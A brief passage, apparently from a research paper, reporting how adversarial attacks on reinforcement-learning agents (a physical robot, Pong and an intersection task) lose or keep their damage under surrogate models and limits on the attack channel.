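A better objective can make up for a poor gradient, as the safety score did on the physical robot. The effect was even larger in Pong, where AAT retained at least 90% of its damage using the same surrogates with which FGSM retained almost none.

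Limits on the channel can reduce an attack's damage more than lacking the weights does. At the intersection, these limits alone reduced the white-box attack's damage to 23% of its unrestricted level, and also having to use a surrogate reduced it only slightly further, to 22%.

The same limits explain why having the weights helped so little there. The attacker could only raise two numbers, so at full strength it had just four options for each report, including doing nothing. On the robot, the attacker could move 130 numbers up or down, and a surrogate could be wrong about any of them.
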